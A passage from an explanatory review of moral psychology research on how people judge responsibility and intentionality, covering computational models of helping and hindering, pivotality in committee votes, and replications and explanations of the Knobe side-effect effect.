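where γ is how much weight i gives to other people and αᵢⱼ is how much i values person j. The values of α come mostly from general principles: each kind of relationship, such as being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other or simply being a person, has its own weight, and αᵢⱼ adds up the weights of all the relationships that i and j share. So if Hank's brother differs from a stranger only in being family, he is worth 30 strangers when the weight for family is 29 times the weight for people in general.

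In the 2015 model, the researchers chose the weight of 30 themselves. In the 2017 model, a learner infers such weights from other people's choices by applying Bayes' rule to a softmax model of choice. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it can learn about the whole group by watching a few of them. Learners then move their own weights towards those of people they value, and adjust them when they come to care about someone their principles had left out. This could explain why societies differ in how much they favour relatives, and how their values change. Simulations of a society of 20 agents show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way.

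The 2017 utility function depends only on how people fare, so its value is the same whether the man on the loop stops the trolley or a heavy object behind him does. This matches the responses in Zimmerman's and May's studies, but Mikhail found that people judged the two cases differently, as did Hauser and colleagues.

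## How do intention and causation combine in judgments of responsibility?

Suppose Sam mows at seven to wake his neighbours, but their dog already woke them at six. He meant to wake them but made no difference. Wu and colleagues give an example with a good intention, in which a young child wants to help with the shopping but slows the parent down. An observer can use inverse planning to infer what Sam and the child were trying to do, but not whether they did it. To judge that, the observer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them.

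The 2015 permissibility formula leaves out what actually happened, which is hard to ignore when judging how responsible someone is for an outcome. *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023) uses a single planning model both to infer intentions and to simulate counterfactuals. The fuller 2026 version includes three experiments.

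### Red, blue and the boxes

A red figure on a small grid has a limited time to reach a star. A blue figure's only goal is either for red to succeed or for red to fail. Boxes block some routes. Red can't move them, but blue can move a box once in each scene. The two figures take turns, and they differ in how much they reason about each other.

| Level | Figure | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
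| 0 | Naive red | The layout of the grid |
| 1 | Naive blue | How a naive red will move |
| 2 | Sophisticated red | What a naive blue is trying to do, and what it will do next |
| 3 | Sophisticated blue | What a sophisticated red believes about blue |

Blue's reward depends on red's, much as in *Help or Hinder*:

blue's reward = χ × red's estimated reward + 13 × P(red believes what blue wants it to believe) − cost of blue's action

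Here χ is 1 if blue wants to help and −1 if it wants to hinder. The middle term applies only to the sophisticated blue, which also cares how its intentions appear. It may want to hinder while seeming helpful, and this deception can work because the sophisticated red assumes that blue is naive.

The model starts with equal probabilities that blue is helping or hindering red, and updates them after each of blue's moves. It then simulates the scene 1,000 times without blue. At each step, red has a one-in-ten chance of repeating the move it actually made. Once red leaves its actual path, it plans its own route to the star, with some random error. If red missed the star in the original scene but reaches it in 850 of the simulations, the probability that the outcome would have been different without blue is 0.85.

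A linear formula joins the two parts:

responsibility = a + b × intention + c × counterfactual

"Intention" is how sure observers are that blue wanted the outcome that occurred, and "counterfactual" is how sure they are that it would not have occurred without blue. The weights b and c come from fitting the formula to people's ratings.

### Testing the formula

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 scenes with naive figures. Each of four groups of 50 answered a different question on a 100-point scale: what blue intended to do, whether red would have succeeded if blue hadn't been there, how much effort blue exerted, or how responsible blue was for red's success or failure. Because the groups were separate, answers to one question couldn't affect answers to another, as they could in the 2015 trolley experiment.

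The model's output correlated at 0.93 with people's judgments of intention and at 0.97 with their counterfactual judgments, after the researchers adjusted its noise settings to fit those judgments. To predict responsibility, the researchers used the other groups' average ratings in the formula instead of the model's output. The responsibility results therefore show which judgments people combine, but do not test the whole model from blue's first move to the final rating.

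Both intention and causation affected how responsible people held blue. In two scenes, blue blocked red's way and red failed to reach the star, but red would have reached it without blue in only one of them. People held blue more responsible in that scene. When red succeeded despite blue's attempt to hinder it, people gave blue little responsibility for the success.

The second experiment used sophisticated figures and 24 scenes. Of its 150 participants, 50 judged intention, 50 judged the counterfactual and 50 judged responsibility. In one scene, blue picks up a box, as if to clear the way, and then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue hindered red by changing what red believed, and participants recognized the trick. The table gives each model's correlation with average responsibility ratings.

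| Basis for predicting responsibility | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Surface features | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The surface features were the outcome, the number of steps each figure took, and how far any box moved. They were poor predictors, probably because the same few steps can help or hinder depending on where the boxes are. Effort has a similar problem, because blue can work just as hard to clear red's path as to block it.

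The combined formula fits best in both experiments, but the weight on intention fell from 0.69 in the first to 0.38 in the second, while the weight on the counterfactual rose from 0.25 to 0.55. The next table applies both sets of weights to cases in which red fails and observers are certain about everything. Its values are predictions calculated from the published weights, not participants' ratings.

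| Blue wanted to | Without blue, red would have | Responsibility, weights from experiment 1 | Responsibility, weights from experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinder | Succeeded | 97 | 98 |
| Hinder | Failed anyway | 72 | 43 |
| Help | Succeeded | 28 | 60 |
| Help | Failed anyway | 3 | 5 |

The two versions agree when a person both intended and caused an outcome, or did neither. They disagree when only one of these is true, and those are the cases this research was meant to explain. A failed saboteur is far more responsible than a clumsy helper under the first set of weights, but less responsible under the second.

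The best model also differed between individuals. The combined formula was best for 30 of the 50 people who judged responsibility in the first experiment, but for only 14 of 50 in the second. The counterfactual model was best for about 20 of the others and the intention model for about 15. Wu and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment were less certain what blue intended and what would have happened without it, so different people relied on different things. The combined formula's good average fit in that experiment doesn't show that most people combine the two judgments, because a group in which some people consider only intention and others only the counterfactual would produce a similar average.

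### When red should have known better

In the third experiment, participants judged red's responsibility as well as blue's. Blue either helped red in both of two successive rounds or hindered it in both, and red always failed in the second. In the helping scenes, red accepted the help in the first round but took another route in the second. In the hindering scenes, it fell for the same obstruction twice. Fifty people saw both rounds and another fifty saw only the second.

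Those who had seen both rounds held red much more responsible for the second failure (72.7 out of 100, against 44.0) and blue somewhat less (49.9, against 59.5). To explain the ratings of red, the researchers used a different counterfactual. They kept blue in the scene and asked whether red would have succeeded if it had started with different beliefs about blue's intentions. Predictions from this counterfactual correlated at 0.79 with the ratings of red, while predictions from intention and the original counterfactual together correlated at 0.98 with the ratings of blue.

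This may partly explain why people blame victims, since they can imagine the victim acting on better information. Puzzlingly, people who watched blue hinder red twice were more divided about blue's intentions than people who watched it once, although a second obstruction should make the intention clearer.

### Effort as a sign of desire

Wu's team counted all of blue's effort, whatever it was for. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) used effort more selectively. Their animations show an agent, a potential victim and a fireball. The fireball can burn the victim, who can't see it. The agent can see it and is immune. The agent may, for instance, push the victim into the fireball's path.

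In an early manuscript of the paper, Sosa and colleagues apply the reasoning of *The Naïve Utility Calculus* to harm: someone who works hard to hurt another person must want the harm a lot. The model's moral judgment is proportional to that desire, which it estimates by adding up the physical effort that went into the harm:

badness ∝ value the agent places on the harm ∝ [sum of the effort the agent spent on causing it]

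The model doesn't count running in circles beforehand. This distinguishes it from moral kinematics, a rival theory in which people judge directly from visible features such as the distance the agent travelled. The published version of the model also includes the agent's causal role.

When 46 people compared pairs of clips, they judged the agent who made more effort to be worse 79% of the time. In the next experiment, predictions based on effort and causal role together correlated at 0.91 with average moral ratings. But a model based on eight visible features, including distance, duration and collisions, predicted the ratings about as well, and it was the best model for 18 of the 41 people who gave moral ratings. The evidence that people infer mental states to make moral judgments is therefore weaker here than in the grid world, where visible features failed to predict the judgments.

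Suppose two people each want a rival to miss a train. One takes a second to turn a signpost round, and the other spends an hour dragging a barrier across the road. Both clearly intend the result and succeed. Under Wu's formula they are equally responsible for the missed train, but under the effort model the second person behaved worse. People could accept both answers, because how badly someone behaved is a different question from how responsible they are for the result.

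### Goalkeepers, committees and character

In experiments by Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, in *Lucky or clever?* (2018), people gave a goalkeeper more credit for saving a penalty by diving left than by diving right if the striker usually shot right. Neither intention nor causal role can explain this difference, because every goalkeeper wants to save the penalty and, in a simple model with two corners, the choice of corner always decides the result.

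The explanation is that the unexpected save looks like skill. When a game-show contestant bets on the unlikely colour of a spinner and wins, people give less credit than for a sensible bet, because nobody can foresee where a spinner will stop. Gerstenberg and colleagues model this by asking how much an action changes an observer's expectation of how well the person will do in future. They add the person's causal role, which they measure as

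pivotality = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's choice to decide the outcome. Across their second and third experiments, with 123 participants in all, the two factors together correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings on held-out cases. The change in expectation alone reached 0.70 and pivotality alone 0.63.

Pivotality also differs from a causal score based on whether removing one person would change the outcome. Suppose a policy needs two votes and all five members of a committee support it. The policy would still pass if any one member were removed, so each gets a causal score of zero. But if three of a member's colleagues had voted no, only two supporters would have been left and that member's vote would have been decisive, so each member has a pivotality of 1/4.

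Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) tested committees like this one in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*. On the line they fitted to people's ratings, a decisive vote has an importance of about 88 out of 100 and one vote among five has an importance of about 39, so people evidently don't treat the fifth vote as irrelevant.

Langenhoff and colleagues measured what a vote reveals about the voter by how surprising the vote was, for instance because the voter broke with their party. Surprise mattered much less here than it had for goalkeepers. In an experiment with 208 people and 170 voting patterns, the full model's predictions correlated with responsibility ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the causal part alone and 0.29 for surprise alone. Adding surprise reliably improved the predictions, but only slightly.

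### From boxes to moral cases

Wu's team say that they studied hindering rather than harming, and missing a star is a minor loss. There is some evidence that moral judgments also depend on intention and causation. Cushman and Young found that the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgments through judgments of intention, while the distinction between acting and failing to act does so mainly through judgments of causation.

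The proportions are less likely to carry over. In their third experiment, Langenhoff and colleagues told some people that a committee was voting to change the font of government documents, and others that it was voting to bring back corporal punishment in schools. Moving from a pivotality of 1/2 to a decisive vote added about 19 points to responsibility ratings for the font change. It added about 5 points for corporal punishment, and the data are compatible with no effect. Pivotality made no difference when another group rated how morally wrong the vote for corporal punishment was.

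A fourth experiment, in which 50 people judged 24 policies, only partly agreed with the earlier results. The importance of a vote did not matter less for bad policies, but surprise, which the third experiment had not measured, mattered more. Average ratings of responsibility and importance correlated at 0.99, while ratings of wrongness and importance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Causal role therefore clearly matters to judgments of responsibility for an outcome and hardly matters to judgments of wrongness, but whether it matters less for responsibility in moral cases is unsettled. The wording may explain part of this. "How responsible was blue for red's failure?" can partly mean "How far did blue cause it?", and this ambiguity led researchers to abandon the term.

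Kupfer and colleagues report that the weight people give to mental states also varies with culture, the relationship between the people involved and the kind of wrong. They argue that people look into a wrongdoer's intentions when knowing them is worth the mental effort and social risk. Someone watching an animation in an experiment faces almost none of that effort or risk, which is another reason not to treat the fitted weights as constants.

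Adding intention and causation also fails in extreme cases. If a man performs a rain dance to ruin his rival's wedding and it rains, he intended the rain but made no difference to it. The weights from Wu's first experiment still give him a responsibility of 72 out of 100. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own additive formula. They would not expect people to hold someone responsible if the person's action could not have made a difference in any possible situation.

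Choosing the counterfactual is also harder in moral cases. If a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown, the swimmer would still have drowned had the lifeguard not been there. People blame the lifeguard because they compare what happened with what a lifeguard ought to have done. Wu and colleagues call the choice of counterfactual a key open question, and note that people might instead imagine a reasonable person, or themselves, in the agent's place. A model that covered the lifeguard case would need norms, which the grid world lacks.

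The grid world also lacks side effects. Blue's only aim is to help or hinder red, so it intends every effect on red that it foresees. If blue had its own star to reach, and could get there only by pushing a box into red's path, observers would have to decide how responsible blue was for red's failure, which it expected but did not want.

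## Are harmful side effects really judged more intentional than helpful ones?

Suppose Sam knows that his mower will wake the neighbours in time for a flight they would otherwise miss, but he doesn't care and only wants to mow. It sounds odd to say that he helped them intentionally, and less odd to say that he disturbed them intentionally if he wakes them on an ordinary Sunday. Knobe tested this kind of contrast in 2003. A few years earlier, he and Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe came to think that this conclusion was too hasty, and that people's answers depend on whether the effect is good or bad.

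He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one version and helping it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted harm or benefit follows.

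Participants rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said it was intentional, while 77% of those who read about the benefit said it was not.

Knobe worried that this result might be peculiar to stories about companies and pollution, so he wrote a second pair of stories and gave them to 42 other people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends his squad to the top. In one version this moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other it moves them out of it. 77% said he intentionally put them in the line of fire, while 70% said he did not intentionally take them out of it.

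Across the two experiments, participants also gave the agent more blame for the harm (4.8 points) than praise for the benefit (1.4 points). Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may cause the difference in judgments of intentionality, although a correlation can't show which judgment influences the other.

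### Repeating the chairman study

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 well-known experiments in *Many Labs 2*, using many samples and settings and protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance. For the chairman story, they found a standardised effect of 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 1.80), compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original experiment. This measures the gap between two groups in units of the typical spread within them, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. In a separate project to repeat studies from experimental philosophy, researchers also judged their repetition of the chairman study a success.

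The most precise estimate comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which gave a slightly shortened translation of the story to a random sample of people in Germany. Of the 1,152 people who read about the harm, 90.5% said the chairman caused it intentionally, and of the 1,143 who read about the benefit, 92.5% said he did not cause it intentionally. No earlier study of the chairman story had found a higher percentage of people who judged the harm intentional.

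Each person read only one version, so the survey doesn't directly show how many people would judge the two differently, but its percentages can be used to calculate a minimum. At most 9.5% would deny that the harm was intentional, and at most 7.5% would say that the benefit was intentional. So at least 83% would call the harm intentional and the benefit unintentional, assuming that reading one version doesn't affect answers to the other.

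Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also asked about blame and praise, on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages were 5.18 for blame and 2.44 for praise. They were 5.34 and 3.90 among people who said the chairman acted intentionally, and 3.70 and 2.32 among people who said he didn't. So people blamed him for the harm more than they praised him for the benefit, even when they gave the same answer about intentionality.

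The asymmetry was stronger in some groups than in others. The table shows how much larger or smaller the gap between the two versions was in each group, after accounting for the other characteristics the researchers measured.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants | People without a migration background | 20 points smaller |
| People with children under nine | People with no children at home | 13 points smaller |
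| Members of a religious community | Non-members | 7 points smaller |
| Women | Men | 5 points larger |
| Managers | Non-managers | 11 points larger |

These differences are leads for further research, because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The evidence for the difference between men and women is weak, and personality made no detectable difference. Second-generation immigrants answered much like people without a migration background, so the researchers suggest that familiarity with local norms or with the language may matter. The version of the story affected answers far more than the readers' characteristics did.

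### Other stories give weaker results

A decade earlier, *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect* (Lau and Reisenzein, 2016) had reported much less consistent results from German students. Its first two stories described harmful side effects. In one, a minister of education starts a programme that will improve universities but leave many applicants without a place. In the other, a sniper fires at an enemy officer although the muzzle flash will reveal his own position. Among 320 students, only 30% said that the minister intentionally deprived applicants of a place, and 33% that the sniper intentionally revealed himself.

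The researchers then tried the chairman story and several others from earlier studies. The table compares the shares of participants who called the harmful side effect intentional. The German figures for the chairman and the terrorist are ranges across experiments, and the sniper figure is from the first experiment only.

| Story | Earlier study | German students |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 58% to 76% |
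| Terrorist | 92% | 47% to 49% |
| Soft drink | 95% | 44% |
| Sniper | 55% | 33% |

A majority judged the harmful side effect intentional in only two of the 11 stories: the chairman story and a new, close imitation of it in which the head of a drug company raises the price of a medicine. The German language can't explain this result, because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues used the same German word for "intentionally", *absichtlich*, and found a larger asymmetry than almost anyone before them. The content of the story seems to matter more. Lau and Reisenzein suspect that readers rely on stereotypes about the agent's social role, such as what company bosses are like.

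The experiments showed little sign that participants relied on what the agent said. In some versions of the story, the chairman openly regrets the harm, and more than 80% of participants still said he caused it intentionally. Giving him a better goal, making products cheaper and more durable, didn't make participants less likely to say this either. However, each version had only about 20 participants, so these experiments could have missed moderate effects.

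Lau and Reisenzein counted a story as showing the effect only if more than half of the participants called the harm intentional. Their results are less negative if the effect only requires that people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. In their last experiment, which included helpful versions of three stories, 49% to 71% called the harmful side effects intentional and only 8% to 10% called the helpful ones intentional. They found no reliable difference for six other stories, but they had only 45 readers for these and no helpful versions, so they used the 10% figure for comparison.

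Rasouli Manesh (2025), in *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, reports a failure to replicate the effect in Iran. The experiment used 16 stories about a colonel and gave each to 26 students. The colonel chooses a battle plan to stay alive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill the enemy. He doesn't care that the plan will also bring either a medal or disgrace, to him or to his comrades. According to the abstract, none of the stories showed the asymmetry, but the paper itself counts seven of the 16 as contradicting the effect.

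The statistical test is a weak basis for either claim. It compared the students' answers with the 82% and 23% from Knobe's park study, so it could show that their answers differed from those figures, but not that they judged harm and help alike. The combined counts for the individual stories seem to show a smaller asymmetry. About 50% of the answers to the harmful stories were "intentional" (105 of 208), compared with 35% of the answers to the helpful ones (73 of 208). Rasouli Manesh therefore gives good evidence that the original percentages don't hold for these stories, but didn't test how Iranians respond to the chairman story.

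Most of these experiments gave each person one version of a story, or used only a few stories. Researchers at two British universities wrote 24 new stories, some with harmful side effects and some with helpful ones, and had each of 78 students read them all. The agents in these stories say they are not able to be concerned with the side effect, rather than "I don't care", which readers might take as a sign of hostility. The students still rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, whether the story introduced the agent as a good person or a bad one. The agent's character had some influence, with good people getting higher ratings for helpful side effects and bad people for harmful ones.

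In a second experiment, 52 students read stories in which the side effect fell on someone sympathetic, such as disabled children, or unsympathetic, such as imprisoned murderers. They rated harm as more intentional when it fell on the sympathetic recipients, but help as more intentional when it went to the unsympathetic ones. So whether a side effect counts as bad depends on who receives it, not only on whether the question calls it "harm" or "help".

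### Do people mean what they say?

*Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* (Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2016) describes two objections to Knobe's reading of his results. One is that something other than morality could explain the whole difference. The other is that participants' answers may not reflect what they think, in which case the question itself would be producing the effect.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman developed the second objection in 2004. If someone asks whether the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, "no" can sound like an excuse for him. So people who think he deserves blame may say "yes" even if they don't believe he acted intentionally. In the version where he helps the environment, there is nothing to excuse, so people say what they think. Philosophers call this a pragmatic account, because it concerns what people convey by an answer rather than what the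 words literally mean.

*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) supports this kind of account. When participants could choose among several descriptions of what the agent did, few chose one that said he brought about the bad side effect intentionally. Participants distinguished between acting "intentionally" and acting "knowingly", even for immoral acts. In other experiments in the paper, judgments of intentionality followed what the agent wanted, for both moral and non-moral actions. Guglielmo and Malle conclude that blameworthiness doesn't distort these judgments.

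But people who choose the best description from a list don't necessarily reject the others. Someone might think the chairman harmed the environment both knowingly and intentionally, and choose "knowingly" because it captures his attitude better. To find out whether people reject "intentionally", researchers need to let them judge each description separately.

Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood thought that earlier tests had failed because they didn't let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. In 2021 they asked some participants to rate a long statement saying that he didn't intentionally harm the environment, but that he harmed it knowingly, is morally responsible and deserves blame for it. These participants tended to agree, about as strongly as others agreed with the simple statement that he didn't intentionally *help* the environment. Lindauer and Southwood took this to show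 that the effect disappears once people can express disapproval in another way.

But the statement makes several claims at once, so people might accept it because they strongly agree with the part about blame, even though they disagree with the part about intention. Three critics tested this in 2022. They first asked 67 people to rank four statements, which combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with blame or no blame. Two of the statements condemned the chairman equally strongly, but 52% of people ranked the one with "intentionally" first, while 21% chose the one with "not intentionally".

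Their third experiment is a cleaner test because it let people express blame before they judged intention. The 54 participants first rated whether the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and deserved blame, and then separately rated whether he harmed it intentionally. On average they agreed with both statements, and none accepted the first and rejected the second. This counts heavily against the pragmatic account. It also suggests that participants in Guglielmo and Malle's experiments chose "knowingly" over "intentionally" because they had to pick one.

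In the critics' second experiment, half of the 50 people who rated all four statements together agreed both that the blameworthy chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he didn't harm it intentionally. They may have been careless, or they may have used "intentionally" in both of the senses that Nichols and Ulatowski proposed. When Nichols and Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers about the chairman, those who said he acted intentionally tended to mention what he knew, and those who denied it tended to mention his motive.

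A newer objection is that people may associate the word "intentionally" with wrongdoing. *The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"* (2026) examines how Americans use the word in a large collection of texts, where it occurs 7,511 times. It mostly accompanies violence, deception, theft and other bad conduct, and fewer than 10% of its uses are positive. The adjective it most often accompanies is "misleading". People also use it with verbs like "murder" and "deceive", which already imply an intention, so they don't seem to use it only to make clear whether an act was deliberate. If speakers do associate the word with wrongdoing, "intentionally harmed" will sound natural and "intentionally helped" odd, whatever the chairman had in mind.

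Masaharu Mizumoto's experiments in 2018 fit this idea. He left out the story and asked only how natural it sounded to combine such adverbs with various verbs, in English and Japanese. The asymmetry remained, though its strength depended on the language and the adverb. This suggests that habits of speech contribute to the results, but not that they are the whole cause, because people may use "intentionally" mostly about bad acts for the reason Knobe proposed, or because they argue more often about whether harm was deliberate. A general habit also can't easily explain why the same German word got such different answers in the chairman and sniper stories.

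### Asking about the agent's intention

The wording of the question makes a large difference. When Lau and Reisenzein gave 123 students the chairman story, 76% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 32% said it was his intention to harm it. The German words, *absichtlich* and *Absicht*, are as closely related as the English ones, so the gap doesn't come from two unrelated terms.

In their third experiment, they rewrote nine stories so that the agent wanted the side effect for its own sake or needed it to reach his main goal. The minister of education, for instance, now also wants to stop student numbers from rising. In the original stories, on average 32% of participants said that the agent brought about the harm intentionally and 18% that he intended it. In the rewritten ones, the figures were 81% and 76%. People therefore answer the two questions similarly when the agent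 aims at the outcome, but their answers can differ when he doesn't. In this experiment, that difference was statistically reliable for only four of the nine original stories, which did not include the chairman story.

In these experiments, participants answered questions about the agent's intention only for stories with harmful outcomes. The results show that fewer people attribute an intention to the chairman than say he acted intentionally, but they don't show how much of the asymmetry between harm and help remains when people are asked about intention. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie remark that the asymmetry is much weaker for intention, which fits these results.

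The 2015 trolley experiment used the phrase "in order to", which refers to purpose even more directly. The chairman started the programme in order to make money, and nothing in the story implies that he started it in order to harm the environment. The percentages for "intention" might be somewhat different for "in order to", because a question about someone's intention leaves more room for interpretation.

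### Companies, knowledge and belief

The agent can also be a company. John Michael and András Szigeti (2019) removed the chairman from the story and asked about ACME Inc., the company whose policies lead it to start the programme. A later repetition with 289 Americans also asked what ACME knew and believed. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 8.

| Question about ACME | Harm | Help | Standardised effect |
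|---|---|---|---|
| Did it act intentionally? | 6.55 | 5.21 | 0.73 |
| How much blame or praise does it deserve? | 6.84 | 5.33 | 0.85 |
| Did it know what the effect would be? | 6.81 | 5.96 | 0.51 |
| Did it believe there would be this effect? | 6.69 | 6.10 | 0.36 |

Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so people tended to agree that ACME intentionally *helped* the environment too, though less strongly than they agreed about the harm. This result is weaker than the one for the chairman, where most people called the harm intentional and the benefit unintentional.

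A further experiment with 650 people described a board whose three members had to follow the company's rules whatever they thought of the programme. Participants again rated harm as more intentional than help (5.85 against 4.36). They also gave the board lower intentionality ratings when its members personally opposed the programme than when they supported it (4.52 against 5.76). So at least some people seem to judge what a group intends partly by looking at the individuals in it.

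James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found in 2010 that the asymmetry extends to knowledge. They used Knobe's two stories but asked whether the chairman *knew* what the programme would do to the environment. People attributed this knowledge to him more strongly when the effect was harmful, although the vice-president tells him about the effect equally plainly in both stories.

Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022) combined the later research in a meta-analysis, *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, and concluded that the asymmetry for knowledge is robust but varies greatly in size. The size depended on whether the question concerned the agent or an onlooker, and on the kind of norm the agent broke or followed. The language of the study, the phrasing of the question, the stated chance of the outcome and whether the outcome was a side effect at all made no detectable difference.

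That last result makes "side-effect asymmetry" a somewhat misleading name, at least for knowledge. It also limits how much the usage of "intentionally" can explain, since people don't reserve "knew" for wrongdoing. If an explanation covers only "intentionally", the similar pattern for knowledge must be a coincidence or have a separate cause.

### How large and how general the effect is

In the chairman story, the effect is about as well established as any in this field. The gap between the harm and help versions was 59 percentage points in Knobe's park study and 83 in the German population study. The critics' experiments make it unlikely that people call the harm intentional only to avoid excusing the chairman. It is less certain what people mean by "intentional", since many of those who use the word would not say that he intended the harm.

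The size of the effect in that story doesn't reliably predict its size in others. In Lau and Reisenzein's figures, the share of participants who judged a harmful side effect intentional ranged from 76% down to 18%, the lowest figure being for a story about a city planner, and a majority often denied that the harm was intentional. The direction of the effect is more general, appearing in the 24 British stories, the ACME experiments and probably the Iranian counts. However, most participants have been students, online volunteers or residents of Western countries, so the evidence for other populations is thinner.

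On this evidence, we can reasonably predict that more people will say Sam intentionally disturbed his neighbours than will say he intentionally helped them catch their flight. Predicting that most people will call the disturbance intentional is much riskier, because a man mowing his lawn has little in common with a chairman who pollutes for profit.

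## What explains the difference between harmful and helpful side effects?

Knobe's chairman has the same knowledge and the same stated aim in both versions of the story, so researchers have to find some other difference between the versions to explain why people call only the harm intentional. The table lists their main proposals.

| Explanation | What differs between the harm and help stories |
|---|---|
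| Blame | How much readers want to condemn or praise the chairman |
| Trade-off | Whether he accepts a cost in order to make a profit |
| Evidence about the mind | How much his decision reveals about his attitude |
| Deeper values | Whether the side effect fits what he values |
| Rules about norms | Whether he breaks a norm or follows one |
| Shifting threshold | What attitude readers expect him to have |
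| Causal dependence | Whether the side effect depended on his attitude |

All of these fit the original story, which is what their authors designed them to explain. Other stories do more to separate them.

### Blame

Perhaps people want to blame the chairman for the harm, and justify the blame by saying he caused it intentionally. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke developed versions of this explanation. On their view, people don't normally regard side effects as intentional, and the chairman story makes them misapply the concept of intentional action.

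There is some evidence that blame affects judgments about causation. People are more inclined to name someone as the cause of an outcome when that person has broken a norm. But Kirfel and Phillips, in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, cite studies in which this tendency was weaker when the outcome was good and people therefore had nothing to condemn.

Cova's review, *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, describes a finding that blame can't easily explain. Liane Young and colleagues found the same asymmetry in patients whose brain injuries had reduced their emotional responses. This counts against Nadelhoffer's suggestion that a negative emotional reaction to the chairman distorts people's judgment.

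The other finding comes from a story by Jennifer Wright and John Bengson, in which a new programme will raise a company's profits but reduce its sales in New Jersey. Most participants said the chairperson intentionally reduced the sales. When the programme increased sales in New Jersey instead, most said the chairperson did not do this intentionally. Yet participants gave no more blame for the decrease than praise for the increase.

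Wright and Bengson therefore replaced blame with responsibility, and suggested that people assume an agent who is responsible for an outcome brought it about intentionally. Cova objects that people with Asperger syndrome still show the asymmetry even though they give the chairman a lot of praise for helping the environment, which implies that they hold him responsible. So blame may make the asymmetry larger in the chairman story, but it isn't necessary for an asymmetry.

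### Costs accepted for a benefit

Edouard Machery's *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), an earlier paper with the same title as Cova's review, proposes an explanation that doesn't involve morality. The chairman who harms the environment accepts a cost to get a benefit, and people think of costs as incurred intentionally. The chairman who helps the environment gets a second benefit.

To test this, Machery wrote a story about Joe, who is thirsty and wants the largest smoothie a shop sells. In one version, the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more. In the other, she tells him that it comes in a commemorative cup. In both versions, Joe replies that he doesn't care about that and buys the drink. Of the 62 students who read about the dollar, 95% said he paid it intentionally. Of the 64 who read about the cup, 45% said he obtained it intentionally. Most students in both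 groups called what Joe did neutral, rather than blameworthy or praiseworthy.

This is good evidence that a similar asymmetry can arise without blame. It is weaker evidence for the trade-off explanation, because paying the extra dollar is arguably not a side effect. Joe pays it because the shop won't sell him the drink otherwise, so paying is his means of getting the drink. The chairman, by contrast, doesn't harm the environment as a means of making money. Machery counts means as costs, but most philosophers would call a means intentional whether or not it is costly.

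A story by Joshua Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow creates a different problem. A terrorist is pleased to learn that someone else has planted a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans. Then he discovers that his son is inside. He thinks it is wrong to save Americans, but he can't rescue his son without saving them too, so he defuses the bomb. Saving the Americans is plainly a cost to him, but only 23% of participants said that he saved them intentionally, according to Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*.

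Machery left open whether the agent or the reader has to see the side effect as a cost. If it is the reader, the terrorist is no longer a counterexample, because most readers think that saving the Americans is good. But a story by Mele and Cushman is a problem for his view either way. A woman fills in a pond to prevent a mosquito infestation. She knows that this will sadden the children who play there, and she deeply regrets it. Both she and the reader see the children's sadness as a cost, yet most participants said that she did not make them sad intentionally.

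Frank Hindriks tries to account for both stories by adding a condition about indifference. In his view, someone brings about a side effect intentionally if he believes it is a reason not to act and goes ahead without caring about it. The chairman fits this description, but the terrorist and the woman care about their side effects. Hindriks also wants to keep the idea that whether someone acts intentionally depends on that person's frame of mind, not on the values of the person judging.

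Cova ran two further studies and concluded that Hindriks's account should be rejected, although its central idea might be usable in another theory. Lau and Reisenzein's finding also counts against the account, since most participants said that the chairman caused the harm intentionally even when he regretted it. An explanation has to show why regret makes a difference for the woman at the pond but not for the chairman.

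### What the decision reveals

Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo suggested in 2010 that the asymmetry reflects a sensible inference. Almost any chairman would start a profitable programme that also helps the environment, so doing it reveals little about him. Fewer would start one that harms the environment, so doing that reveals that he cares very little about it, or even doesn't mind causing harm. More generally, breaking a norm reveals more about a person's attitudes than following one. Papadopoulos and Hayes (2018) call this explanation the rational-scientist model in *What matters when judging intentionality*.

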